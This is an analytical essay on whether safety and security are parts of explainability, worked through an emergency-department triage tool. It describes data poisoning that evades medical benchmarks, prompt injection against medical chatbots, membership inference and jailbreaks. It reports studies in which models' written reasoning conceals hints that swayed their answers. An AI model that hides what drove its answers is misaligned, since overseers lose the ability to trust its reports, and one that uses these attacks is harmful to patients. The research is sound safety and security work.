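# How Explainability, Safety and Security Relate in AI Systems

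## The question and the AI systems it concerns

People look for explainability, safety and security in an AI system before they rely on it. Roughly, a system is explainable if people can understand what it does and why, safe if it does not hurt anyone, and secure if it withstands attempts to break into it, tamper with it or steal from it. These properties overlap in practice, and it isn't obvious that they are separate subjects. Explaining a system well enough might also deal with its safety and security, or these might need their own analyses, such as threat modelling, in which engineers work out who might attack a system and how.

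### A hospital tool that ranks patients

Nurses in an emergency department sort patients by urgency as they arrive. This is triage, and some hospitals now give the nurse a machine's recommendation to work with. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), describe one such tool, which three American emergency departments brought in between 2021 and 2023. (Its name, on the screen that Levin and colleagues show with their paper, is TriageGO.)

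The software uses data that the departments already collect from arriving patients: age, sex, how they arrived, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, blood pressure, main complaint and existing medical problems. From these it estimates three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that they will have emergency surgery, and that they will be admitted to hospital. It then turns the probabilities into a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. If the risk of intensive care, death or surgery is high enough, the software recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission guides the choice among levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommended level within seconds and may follow it or assign another.

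The tool's designers have tried to let staff see why it ranked a patient low. Each recommendation comes with a short explanation in plain language, built with Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP), a method that splits a single prediction into the amounts that each input contributed. A nurse might read that a normal heart rate and a young age pulled the ranking down. Low rankings are common enough for these explanations to matter. After the tool arrived, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. Better sorting or missed illness could explain the larger low-urgency group. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses with an AI triage tool picked out patients who needed critical care more accurately, which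 points towards better sorting. Several people behind the economic study work for the companies Danaher and Radiometer, so independent figures would be useful.

An AI triage tool can harm patients by ranking a case too low or too high. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a review of the evidence by Ashour and El-Banna (2026), explains that a ranking that is too low may delay treatment of a serious illness, while one that is too high uses up scarce staff and worsens crowding for everyone else. In the review's exploratory model, AI triage misses 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits but raises 45 to 120 more false alarms.

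Measured error rates vary widely. In the studies covered by *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, another review, the tools ranked between 2% and 17.2% of cases too low, and none of the studies reported a serious adverse event attributed to the tool. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that on test cases written by clinicians, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, ranked 52% of the emergencies too low, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. That figure doesn't apply to hospital tools, because a consumer chatbot is a different product.

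Some errors follow a pattern that nobody intended. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports an experiment by Jarrett and colleagues on several AI models. The researchers used real emergency records to pair patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They asked the models whom to see first, then added one detail to the summary of the patient who would get worse. Describing that patient as a heavy user of the emergency department switched the models' choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. The error did not require an attacker, though this was a controlled experiment and no hospital acted on the answers.

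The security question is whether someone can tamper with the tool or steal from it. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen with a related kind of hospital software. An attacker might plant false material in a model's training data, alter the finished model, copy it, or use it to extract patients' records. The paper cites work by Alber and colleagues in which misinformation in 0.001% of the training text made a medical model more likely to produce harmful text. Models damaged in this way still did about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital could not have detected the damage from those scores alone.

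### The subset claim and its appeal

The subset claim is that safety, security or both are parts of explainability. Its plausibility depends on what "parts of" means.

Its appeal is easy to see in the triage tool. A nurse who doubts a low ranking wants to know what the tool did with that patient's data. A safety reviewer wants to know which patients it gets wrong, and a security engineer wants to know what it does when someone feeds it altered data. All three want to know what the tool does, and explaining that seems to be all that explainability involves. Someone who knew everything about the tool's behaviour would seem to have the answers to all three questions.

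The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which collects participants' views from a US National Science Foundation workshop, comes close to this for one kind of safety. It counts a system as safe for the people who interact with it if the system can communicate its expected behaviour, reasoning and limitations. But when the participants discussed safety against adversaries, they talked about robustness, resilience and attack models.

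The intuition also has an obvious gap, because a hospital could understand that its tool ranks frequent visitors too low and still keep using it unchanged. Whether this gap defeats the claim depends on what the claim means and on how much of safety and security work consists of finding things out.

### Training, weights and the black box

The claim is more persuasive because engineers can't simply inspect many modern systems to see what they do. This difficulty comes from how engineers build the systems.

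A programmer who wrote a triage program by hand would write rules, such as that oxygen saturation below a certain value means level 2, which a colleague could read and challenge. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples instead. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with input from over 100 experts, describes how this works in deep learning, the method behind today's large general-purpose models. The model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Numbers enter the first layer, pass along connections from layer to layer, and come out at the end as a prediction. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. A unit typically adds up the numbers that reach it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and passes on a result that depends on the sum.

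Before training, the weights are more or less arbitrary and the predictions are useless. During training, software runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. For a triage model, the examples would be past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows, such as whether they went to intensive care or went home. The weights store what the model learns from these examples.

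Training determines what the layers in between represent, without anyone choosing it. In a network that recognises images, for example, early layers might come to pick out edges and later ones faces. An engineer can read every weight in a finished network and still not know why it gave one patient a low probability. A large network has billions of weights, each of which affects many predictions, and none of them contains a written rule. People call such a model a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but can't make sense of what happens in between. The inner workings of general-purpose models "remain poorly understood", as Bengio and colleagues put it, even by the people who built them.

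Secrecy is a different problem from the difficulty of interpreting models, though the two look the same from outside. Bengio and colleagues also note that the public knows little about how companies develop and test most of their advanced models, partly because companies protect trade secrets. A company could end this secrecy by publishing everything, but the published weights would be as hard to interpret as before.

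AI systems also vary in how opaque they are. A triage tool with around ten kinds of input can run on something far smaller than a general-purpose model, sometimes small enough for a person to follow. People can also test a system without seeing how it works. The experiment with the frequent-visitor label needed only the models' answers and the patients' later histories. The researchers found a dangerous tendency without any account of the computation behind it, which is some evidence that people can learn about a system's safety without first explaining how it works.

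### The model and the system around it

The model is only one part of what a hospital installs. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. In the triage tool, the model supplies the probabilities. The system also includes the patient records the model takes as input, the thresholds that turn probabilities into triage levels, the screen, the nurse who reads it, and the permissions that control who may change any of this.

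Things can go wrong in those other parts while the model works correctly. For example, the records software might attach one patient's blood pressure to another patient's file. The model then computes a sound estimate from the wrong data, and the explanation on the screen correctly shows that normal blood pressure lowered the patient's ranking. Or an intruder with a stolen password might raise the threshold for level 2. The model's probabilities and the contribution of each input to them stay the same, but some patients who would have gone straight to a doctor now wait.

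Whether an explanation would expose such faults depends on what it explains. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, observes that work on explainable AI typically examines whether people can interpret a model's output. The paper calls for a broader account of the security-relevant behaviour of the whole system, with its tools, evidence, assumptions and human roles, and with limits on who has authority to do what. It treats explainability as one part of that work, which reverses the subset claim. A defender of the claim could widen "explainability" to cover the whole system. That would make the claim easier to hold, but the word would no longer mean what most work under that name is about.

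### Language models, chains of thought and agents

Much of the current debate concerns language models, which are neural networks that take in text and produce text. Developers first train such a model on a very large amount of text, which teaches it patterns of language and a broad range of information. They then refine it, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Hospitals can use language models to draft clinical notes and help with triage.

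Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written steps answered "sugar cube". One that wrote out its steps considered a pencil and a candle, rejected both, and answered "coffee bean". A chain of thought improves performance on hard problems and reads like the model's explanation of how it reached its answer, but researchers have to check whether the text matches the computation that produced the answer.

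An agent is a language model with additional software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as a web browser, a memory or a hospital's record system. Goh and colleagues imagine a discharge assistant that drafts instructions for patients and prepares changes to their medication. A clinician must approve the changes before the assistant can update the medication list. Without that restriction, a mistaken suggestion would become a wrong prescription in the record.

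Language models are also open to an unusual kind of attack, because they receive both instructions and data as text and may treat a sentence in the data as an instruction. In this attack, called prompt injection, an attacker places text where the model will read it and act on it. If an agent reads imported notes or web pages, the attacker does not need access to the hospital's computers. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations between patients and three commercial models. The models gave unsafe recommendations in 102 of 108 conversations with planted instructions and in 4 of 108 without them. These models were small and are now old, so the exact rate is weak evidence about current ones.

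### What depends on the answer

Buyers in the English health service use NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*, a checklist for digital health products that covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and usability and accessibility. It has no separate area for explainability. The accompanying guidance, *Conduct a DTAC assessment*, names accountable officers and specialists for the separate areas. Goh and colleagues propose a similar split for language models, in which IT security teams check where a model came from and test it for hidden triggers, while clinical governance committees oversee the evaluation of its medical performance. These divisions don't prove that the concepts are distinct, since organisations divide work for many reasons, but they show what a hospital would have to reorganise if it took the subset claim literally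 and gave the whole job to the people who build its explanations.

Explanations, harm and tampering also require different tests. To test the explanations, a hospital would check whether nurses understand them and whether they match what the model did. To test for harm, Jarrett and colleagues recommend running a triage model on past patients and comparing its rankings with what happened to them. Tampering needs separate tests because a model with planted faults can pass the ordinary medical ones. A hospital that considered good explanations sufficient would have no particular reason to run the other tests.

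Another decision is whether to release a system. Ashour and El-Banna pooled four studies of AI triage in adult emergency care and found a 0.874 probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who turns out critically ill than to one who does not. Guessing would give 0.5. They still conclude that this does not establish readiness for clinical use. They ask for trials in several hospitals, checks on how the tool fits into the department's work, and audits of how it treats different groups of patients, but not for explanations. RAND's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS*, the page of a current evaluation project, describes AI triage as already under way in parts of the health service, with little known about how well it works.

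American law gives explanation a role of its own. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device and exempts the rest, and its current guidance on the distinction is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one condition for the exemption is that the software is meant to let health professionals independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. An explanation can therefore help determine whether a product is regulated as a device. But according to another law firm's commentary, Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions may not allow such a review, and it has not said when a decision counts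 as time-critical. A triage tool could display a clear explanation beside every recommendation and still be regulated, because a nurse with a full waiting room may have no time to check it.

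## Explainability and its limits

Whether an AI system is explainable depends on what someone wants to understand about it, who they are, and what situation they are in. Software engineers include these conditions in their definition of "explainable". For example, a triage tool that shows an explanation on the screen may not count as explainable to a nurse who has a full waiting room and no time to read it.

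### Explainable to whom, and about what

*Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) defines explainability relative to an aspect of a system, an audience and a context. A system is explainable in this sense if some explainer can give the audience information that enables them to understand that aspect in that context. The explainer can be the system itself, another program or a person. This definition builds on one from *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019). As restated in *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026), the earlier definition requires a means of producing explanations that make any representative member of a target group understand. A representative member has the knowledge and abilities typical of the group, so maps can still explain something to drivers even if one driver can't read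 them.

A forerunner of that paper, Bohlender and Köhl's *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019), uses the example of a car's navigation system. While following the fastest route home, the system directs the driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a message about an accident. An engineer could find the reason in the message log. The average driver could not, but would understand a symbol on the map marking the accident. If the car offered only the log, its route would be explainable to engineers but not to drivers.

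Chazette and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that shows its findings to a patient, who can't follow them until a doctor explains. On the broad definition, the doctor can serve as the explainer, so the system counts as explainable. But the paper focuses mainly on systems that explain themselves to their users, and on that narrower view this system counts only if its intended users are doctors.

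Whether a system counts as explainable also depends on which aspect of it needs explaining. The triage tool's screen shows a nurse why it ranked one patient low, but not how often it misses a serious illness in patients over 80. A validation study might show that. Chazette and colleagues found many such aspects in the literature, including a system's reasoning, its internal parameters, its intentions and its predictive accuracy. Almost any fact about a system can take the place of X in the definition, including the ways the system can hurt someone. The definition requires only that people can understand the fact, so a system can be explainable with respect to a dangerous fault that it still has.

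Explainability also depends on what counts as understanding. Bohlender and Köhl insist that feeling you have understood isn't enough, and suggest looking at what people can do afterwards, such as whether an engineer can now fix a bug. They add that this test can mislead, since an engineer who is given the fix can apply it without understanding the bug. Leue and colleagues set a weaker requirement, counting information as an explanation if it contributes to understanding, because a single piece of information seldom removes all of someone's confusion. This makes explainability a matter of degree, which fits ordinary experience better than a yes-or-no verdict.

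### Explaining a refused loan

Explanations also differ in whether they cover a single output, the model that produced it, or the whole system around the model. An explanation of one output can be very different from an explanation of the model, as a small example shows.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three inputs. It gives 2 points for every £1,000 of yearly income, subtracts 3 for every £1,000 of debt and 10 for every payment missed in the last two years, and lends to anyone who scores at least 38. An applicant with an income of £35,000, debts of £12,000 and two missed payments gets 70 − 36 − 20 = 14 points, so the lender refuses the loan.

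This model is inherently interpretable, because the formula that people read is the formula that the computer runs. Anyone who knows it can work out the score of any applicant. (It also tells a dishonest applicant which figures to falsify.) To explain this one refusal, the lender could use feature attribution, which divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs. If the average applicant scores 46, the division looks like this:

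| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £35,000 | £40,000 | −10 |
| Debt | £12,000 | £8,000 | −12 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | −10 |
| Total | 14 points | 46 points | −32 |

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. With either an income of £47,000 or debts of £4,000, the applicant would have scored exactly 38 and got the loan. With no missed payments, the score would have been 34, still too low. Income and missed payments lowered the score equally, but of the two, only a change in income could have reversed the decision by itself. An applicant who saw only the attribution could easily be misled.

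Attribution loses more information when inputs interact. Suppose the model also deducts 12 points from anyone who has both debts above £10,000 and at least two missed payments. The applicant's score falls to 2. SHAP, the method behind the triage tool's explanations, would switch the inputs from the average values to the applicant's, one at a time and in every possible order, and average the change each input makes. The extra penalty appears only when the second of the two inputs switches. Debt comes second in half the orders and missed payments in the other half, so each receives 6 of the 12 points. The contributions are −10 for income, −18 for debt and −16 for missed payments.

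A model with no joint penalty could produce the same three numbers for this applicant if it took off 4.5 points per £1,000 of debt and 16 per missed payment, and started everyone with 18 extra points. Paying off £2,000 of debt would gain the applicant 18 points under the model with the joint penalty, but only 9 under the other. The attribution is correct for both models, so the applicant can't tell from it which one the lender uses.

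SHAP is a post-hoc method, meaning it explains a trained model from the outside. People need such methods when the model is a large network whose formula they can't follow. But a post-hoc explanation can differ from what the model does, so someone has to check it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to its audience, and faithful if it matches what produced the result. If the lender told the applicant that missed payments were the reason for the refusal, the explanation would be plausible but misleading. Under the original formula, the lender would also have refused someone with the same income and debts and a perfect payment record. Bohlender and Köhl describe the difference in terms of information. A road map carries information about the roads because it would have looked different if the roads had been different. A made-up story about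 a system lacks this connection, however convincing it is.

For language models, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks faithfulness down into four conditions. The paper uses "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably to mean how feasible it is to get faithful explanations of a model. This is narrower than the relational definition, which also covers things like manuals. In one of the paper's examples, a model works out the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm, and writes down its steps to the answer of 30 cm.

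Two of the conditions concern cause and effect. The written steps must be causally relevant, so a step doesn't help explain the answer if someone could reverse it without changing the answer. The answer must also depend on the steps. If the prompt includes the false hint that the three sides add up to 32, and the model writes out the same geometry before answering 32, the geometry isn't why it gave that answer. The third condition, completeness, requires the steps to include every cause that made an important difference, but not every calculation inside the network.

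The last condition, soundness, requires the steps to follow good rules of reasoning. The paper calls the four conditions jointly necessary, but it also says that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model may itself reason badly. The second claim is more convincing, since a faithful account of bad reasoning would have to include its errors.

Lindsey and colleagues, in work discussed by Barez and colleagues, traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The answer was correct and the method it described was a valid way to add, so someone reading only the text would have had no reason to doubt the description.

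Many researchers still treat a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, as an account of its computation. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that 21.7% did this and built their method or safety argument on it. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so. A language model sorted the papers using extracts from each, so these figures are estimates, and the medical sample is small.

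### Testing written reasoning with hints

Researchers can test faithfulness without opening up a model if they know what influenced its answer, which is easiest when they plant the influence themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put hints into multiple-choice questions and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint when it had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded the models for using such hints, they used them more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends this method and these results.

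Young tested 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that someone had stolen it from the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. A second language model then judged whether the first model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

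Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with an overall rate of 69.7%. Model size explained little of the difference. The type of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged the stolen answer 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier choice only 35.5%. That last hint seldom changed models' answers, so chance switches may make up more of its cases and lower its rate.

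These percentages depend partly on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test against 39% in the earlier one, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a more generous judge could explain the gap. Changing only the judging procedure, to one that first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. Young didn't compare either procedure with human judgements, so it's hard to say which is more accurate.

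The models mentioned the hint much more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, and the gap is wide enough to make this a firmer finding. A rough keyword count found mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only about 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A user who sees only the answer can therefore miss an influence that is plain in the reasoning.

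*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects to the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a model first reasons that a coin would sink in a sea of mercury. After a hint from a supposed professor, it reasons that the coin would float, and answers accordingly. The new reasoning may have led to the new answer, even though it omits why the model changed course. Some other measures of faithfulness, including one that replaces the reasoning with meaningless filler, rate some of the cases that fail the hint test as faithful. The objection shows that a single pass-or-fail result conflates several of the conditions above. It is less reassuring to someone who reads the reasoning to find out what influenced a decision, because the reasoning still leaves out that influence.

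The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports inconsistencies such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and arguing for it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely. Written reasoning seems to be more faithful when the problem is difficult. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work which found that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model that already knows the answer can write reasoning that played no part in reaching it.

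Training can make a model's written reasoning a better guide to how it reached its answer, at least on small tasks. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes models learning arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying them. Changes to the training made the models mention the hints more often and made their answers depend more on the written steps. In *CRoS* (2026), seven differently trained models all abandoned a correct answer for a hinted wrong one. Most invented a justification, but the model trained with the paper's proposed method wrote openly that it was working from the given answer, so a reader could see why it was wrong. Newer models aren't necessarily easier to monitor, though. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra reports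 a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored.

### Why a complete explanation may have to be long

Better training and better methods might make explanations more faithful, but explanations that leave nothing out have a mathematical limit. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove an inequality that connects an AI's performance, the length of its explanation and the complexity of its task, all of which can be measured in bits.

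Log perplexity measures an AI's performance, and lower values are better. It equals −log₂ Q(y | x), where y is the output that the task calls for and Q(y | x) is the probability that the AI gives y for input x. It is 0 bits if the AI is certain to give y, 1 bit if the chance is one in two, and about 10 bits if the chance is one in a thousand.

A completely faithful explanation, in the paper's strict sense, is a text from which a fixed computer program can calculate the probability of every possible output to x, as precisely as anyone likes. Write ℓ for its length in bits. The complexity of the task is its conditional Kolmogorov complexity, C(y | x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. A million repetitions of "01" have a very low complexity, because a one-line loop can print them. A long list with no pattern has a complexity close to its own length, since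 a program can't do much better than to contain the list. Averaged over the cases that the AI meets (the E in the formula), the theorem is:

$$E\big(-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)\big) + E\big(\ell + 2\log_2(\ell+1)\big) \;\ge\; E\big(C(Y \mid X)\big) + c$$

The constant c doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output, and the 2 log₂ term is small compared with ℓ.

The idea behind it is data compression. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the probability the AI assigns to each output and give shorter codes to more likely outputs. The code for y then takes about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. Together, the explanation and the code form a program that produces y from x, and no such program can be shorter than C(y | x).

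In a toy case where c is zero, the task is to reproduce an answer key of 1,000 true-or-false entries with no pattern, so C is about 1,000 bits.

| What the AI does | Log perplexity | Minimum length of a complete explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Knows all 1,000 entries | 0 bits | about 980 bits |
| Knows 600 and guesses 400 | 400 bits | about 580 bits |
| Guesses all 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |

An AI that guesses every entry can be explained completely by saying that it tosses a coin for each one. For an AI that reproduces the whole key, a complete explanation has to more or less contain the key. If the key had a simple pattern, C would be small and a perfect AI could have a short explanation too.

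The theorem is about length, and linking length to human understanding is an assumption. Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for interpretability. They point out that a model's code and weights are already a completely faithful explanation, but one nobody can use. Someone reading day and night at 238 words a minute would read about 4 billion bits a year, while a small model with a billion weights takes up 16 billion bits. A long text could still be easy to follow if it were very regular, but then it would have a short version, and the theorem would apply to that.

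The assumption is reasonable, but the inequality is weaker than it looks. A program can always produce y by simply containing it, so C(y | x) is never much larger than the length of y, and the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output. A triage level is one of five options, which takes about 3 bits to specify, so the theorem rules out nothing of interest for a single patient. For a chatbot's answer of 1,000 characters, it could require an explanation of roughly the same length, which takes about a minute to read. An explanation of the whole model has to cover far more outputs. Treating the outputs for millions of inputs as one long output would give a stronger bound, and the conclusion about human limits is most convincing for explanations of this kind. Nobody can calculate how strong that bound is, because there is no practical way to compute the complexity of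 a task like conversation. Computers wrote poor text until very large models arrived, and Suzuki and Wang infer from this that the complexity is high.

The theorem is also limited to completely faithful explanations, and the paper leaves nearly faithful ones to future work. Partial explanations such as SHAP values and counterfactuals describe some of a model's behaviour and can be short. A surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original, can also be short, and people may be able to explain it completely if they accept that it performs worse. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. To apply that advice to a triage tool, a hospital would first have to work out which patients the tool could harm and who might want to tamper with it, because the model's weights don't contain that information.

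## Safety and security, and how they differ

A hospital would ask safety engineers which patients a triage tool could harm, and security engineers who might tamper with it. The two professions developed largely separately, with their own standards and methods, well before anyone worried about machine learning. The subset claim is that safety, security or both are part of explainability, so it matters what the professions mean by "safety" and "security".

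### Safety as tolerable risk

In everyday speech, a thing is safe if it does no harm. Engineers use a less strict definition, because almost anything useful can hurt someone. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide quoted in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

Engineers reach that verdict by examining hazards. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines a hazard as a condition that can result in a system producing harm. Risk combines the probability that the hazard occurs with the severity of its consequences. One hazard of the triage tool is that a seriously ill patient sits in the waiting room with a low ranking. Harm occurs if the patient gets worse before a doctor sees them. Often a nurse checks the patient again in time to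 prevent this, but the hazard still existed.

The tolerable risk determines how reliable a safeguard must be. Suppose that without a safeguard, 50 seriously ill patients a year would be ranked too low and left waiting, and that the hospital will tolerate one such case every five years. An automatic check that alerts a doctor would then have to cut the risk by a factor of 250, so it could miss at most 0.4% of the cases it should catch. Safety engineers sort such requirements into safety integrity levels. This one belongs to level 2, which covers safeguards that fail 0.1% to 1% of the times they are needed.

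These numbers are hard to obtain for a machine-learning model. Khlaaf points out that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so an engineer can't work out from the design how often the model will fail. Tests on past patients give an estimate, but only for similar patients.

Even with a perfect account of the tool's errors, somebody has to decide whether one case every five years is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the analysis of such risks. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in routine living. Starr also thought that in a democracy, technologists should estimate risks and let others choose the limit. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies now estimate the risks and choose the limit themselves.

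### A system that works as intended can still be unsafe

In discussions of AI, "safety" often means that a system does what people want, which researchers call alignment. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counts a system as aligned when it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends.

Khlaaf argues that this confuses safety with an ordinary system requirement, a statement of what a system should do to meet its makers' needs. A safety requirement limits the harm the system may do in the process. For example, a self-driving car might be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. A matching safety requirement would forbid it to cross a lane boundary if that would make someone travelling at a legal speed accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that reaches the correct lane by cutting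 in front of a lorry has met the system requirement but broken the safety requirement.

The triage tool could have the same problem. Its designers built it to rank patients by their risk of death, intensive care, emergency surgery and admission. A patient who might lose the sight in one eye, but faces none of those outcomes, could wait for hours even though the tool is working as specified.

A system is safe if its makers intend it to avoid every serious harm and it fulfils all their intentions. But makers can only write down the harms they have thought of, and Khlaaf expects complex systems to cause others even when the intentions behind them are good. That seems right, so a hospital would still have to search for hazards after establishing that the tool follows its specification, even though its makers surely didn't intend anyone to go blind. Makers can also have bad intentions, and *Foundational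 Challenges* notes that a developer could use alignment to make a system more dangerous.

*Foundational Challenges* and Khlaaf define safety differently. *Foundational Challenges* calls a system safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to "unplanned, undesirable harms". Khlaaf also counts intended harm. A system designed to hurt people would therefore be unsafe under Khlaaf's definition, but seemingly not under the first, because the harm is planned. The difference doesn't matter for a triage tool, since any harm to patients who wait too long would be unplanned.

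### Security and its adversary

Security starts from things worth protecting. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All anquan Is the Same* in the English version), cites the ISO/IEC 27000 standard, which defines information security as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. In the triage tool, confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the patients' records. Integrity means that nobody changes the records, the model or the thresholds without permission. Availability means that the tool works when a nurse needs it.

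These properties can fail without an attacker, as when a power cut takes the tool offline or an administrator accidentally sends a list of patients to the wrong address. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) therefore describe security through three elements: an asset of value, an adversary who wants to steal, change or disrupt it, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit. They define a system as secure if it stays resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

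An attack may do no medical harm. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) describes membership inference, in which someone who can see only a model's predictions works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. An attacker who did this to the triage tool would learn that a named person was once a patient, but the tool would still rank every patient as before, and a review of its medical errors would not reveal the attack.

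### Direction of harm

These definitions suggest that safety and security differ in the direction of harm. Bloomfield and Rushby, whom Zhao follows, describe safety as concerned with the harm a system does to its environment, and security with the harm the environment does to the system. Khlaaf makes much the same distinction, as do Qi and colleagues.

The distinction between safety and security helps explain a dispute about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot past its restrictions. Some critics see little reason to worry about them because, they say, a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb are too naive to be of use. Qi and colleagues answer that the restriction is a property of the system, and someone has broken it. This is a security failure even if the danger to anyone outside is moderate, and studying it early prepares developers for models whose instructions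 would work. Both sides can be right, since the critics are judging harm to people outside the system and the security researchers are judging harm to the system itself.

The direction of harm depends, however, on what counts as part of the system. An intruder who raises the triage tool's threshold for level 2 attacks the system only if the thresholds are part of it. An engineer responsible for only the model could say that nothing has happened to it. Direction also doesn't distinguish an attacker from a flood in the server room, because in both cases the environment damages the system. Most people who distinguish safety from security this way therefore add intent as a criterion, saying that security mainly concerns malicious actors.

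### Accident or attack

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security mainly by intent. For them, safety is about avoiding unintended harm, and security is about withstanding deliberate attacks. They illustrate the difference with a message that might change on its way to the recipient.

In a simplified version of their example, a doctor sends "20 mg" with a check number, the sum of the digits, which is 2. If noise on the line turns the message into "30 mg", the recipient adds up the digits, gets 3 and notices the error. An attacker who wants the patient to receive 30 mg will send 3 as the check number, so the recipient won't notice the attack even though the change to the dose is the same. To stop the attacker, the doctor needs a message authentication code, a check value that nobody can compute without a secret key.

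Intent also changes the arithmetic. Qi and colleagues explain that work on safety often tries to reduce the average loss over the situations that a system will meet, while work on security tries to reduce the largest loss that an adversary can cause. In symbols, the two goals are:

$$\min_\theta \; E_{x \sim D}\big[L(\theta, x)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\theta \; \max_{a \in A} \; L(\theta, a)$$

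Here θ is everything the designers can adjust, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly things go. On the left, x is a situation from ordinary use, and D gives how often each situation occurs. On the right, a is an action the attacker picks from A, the set of everything the attacker can do.

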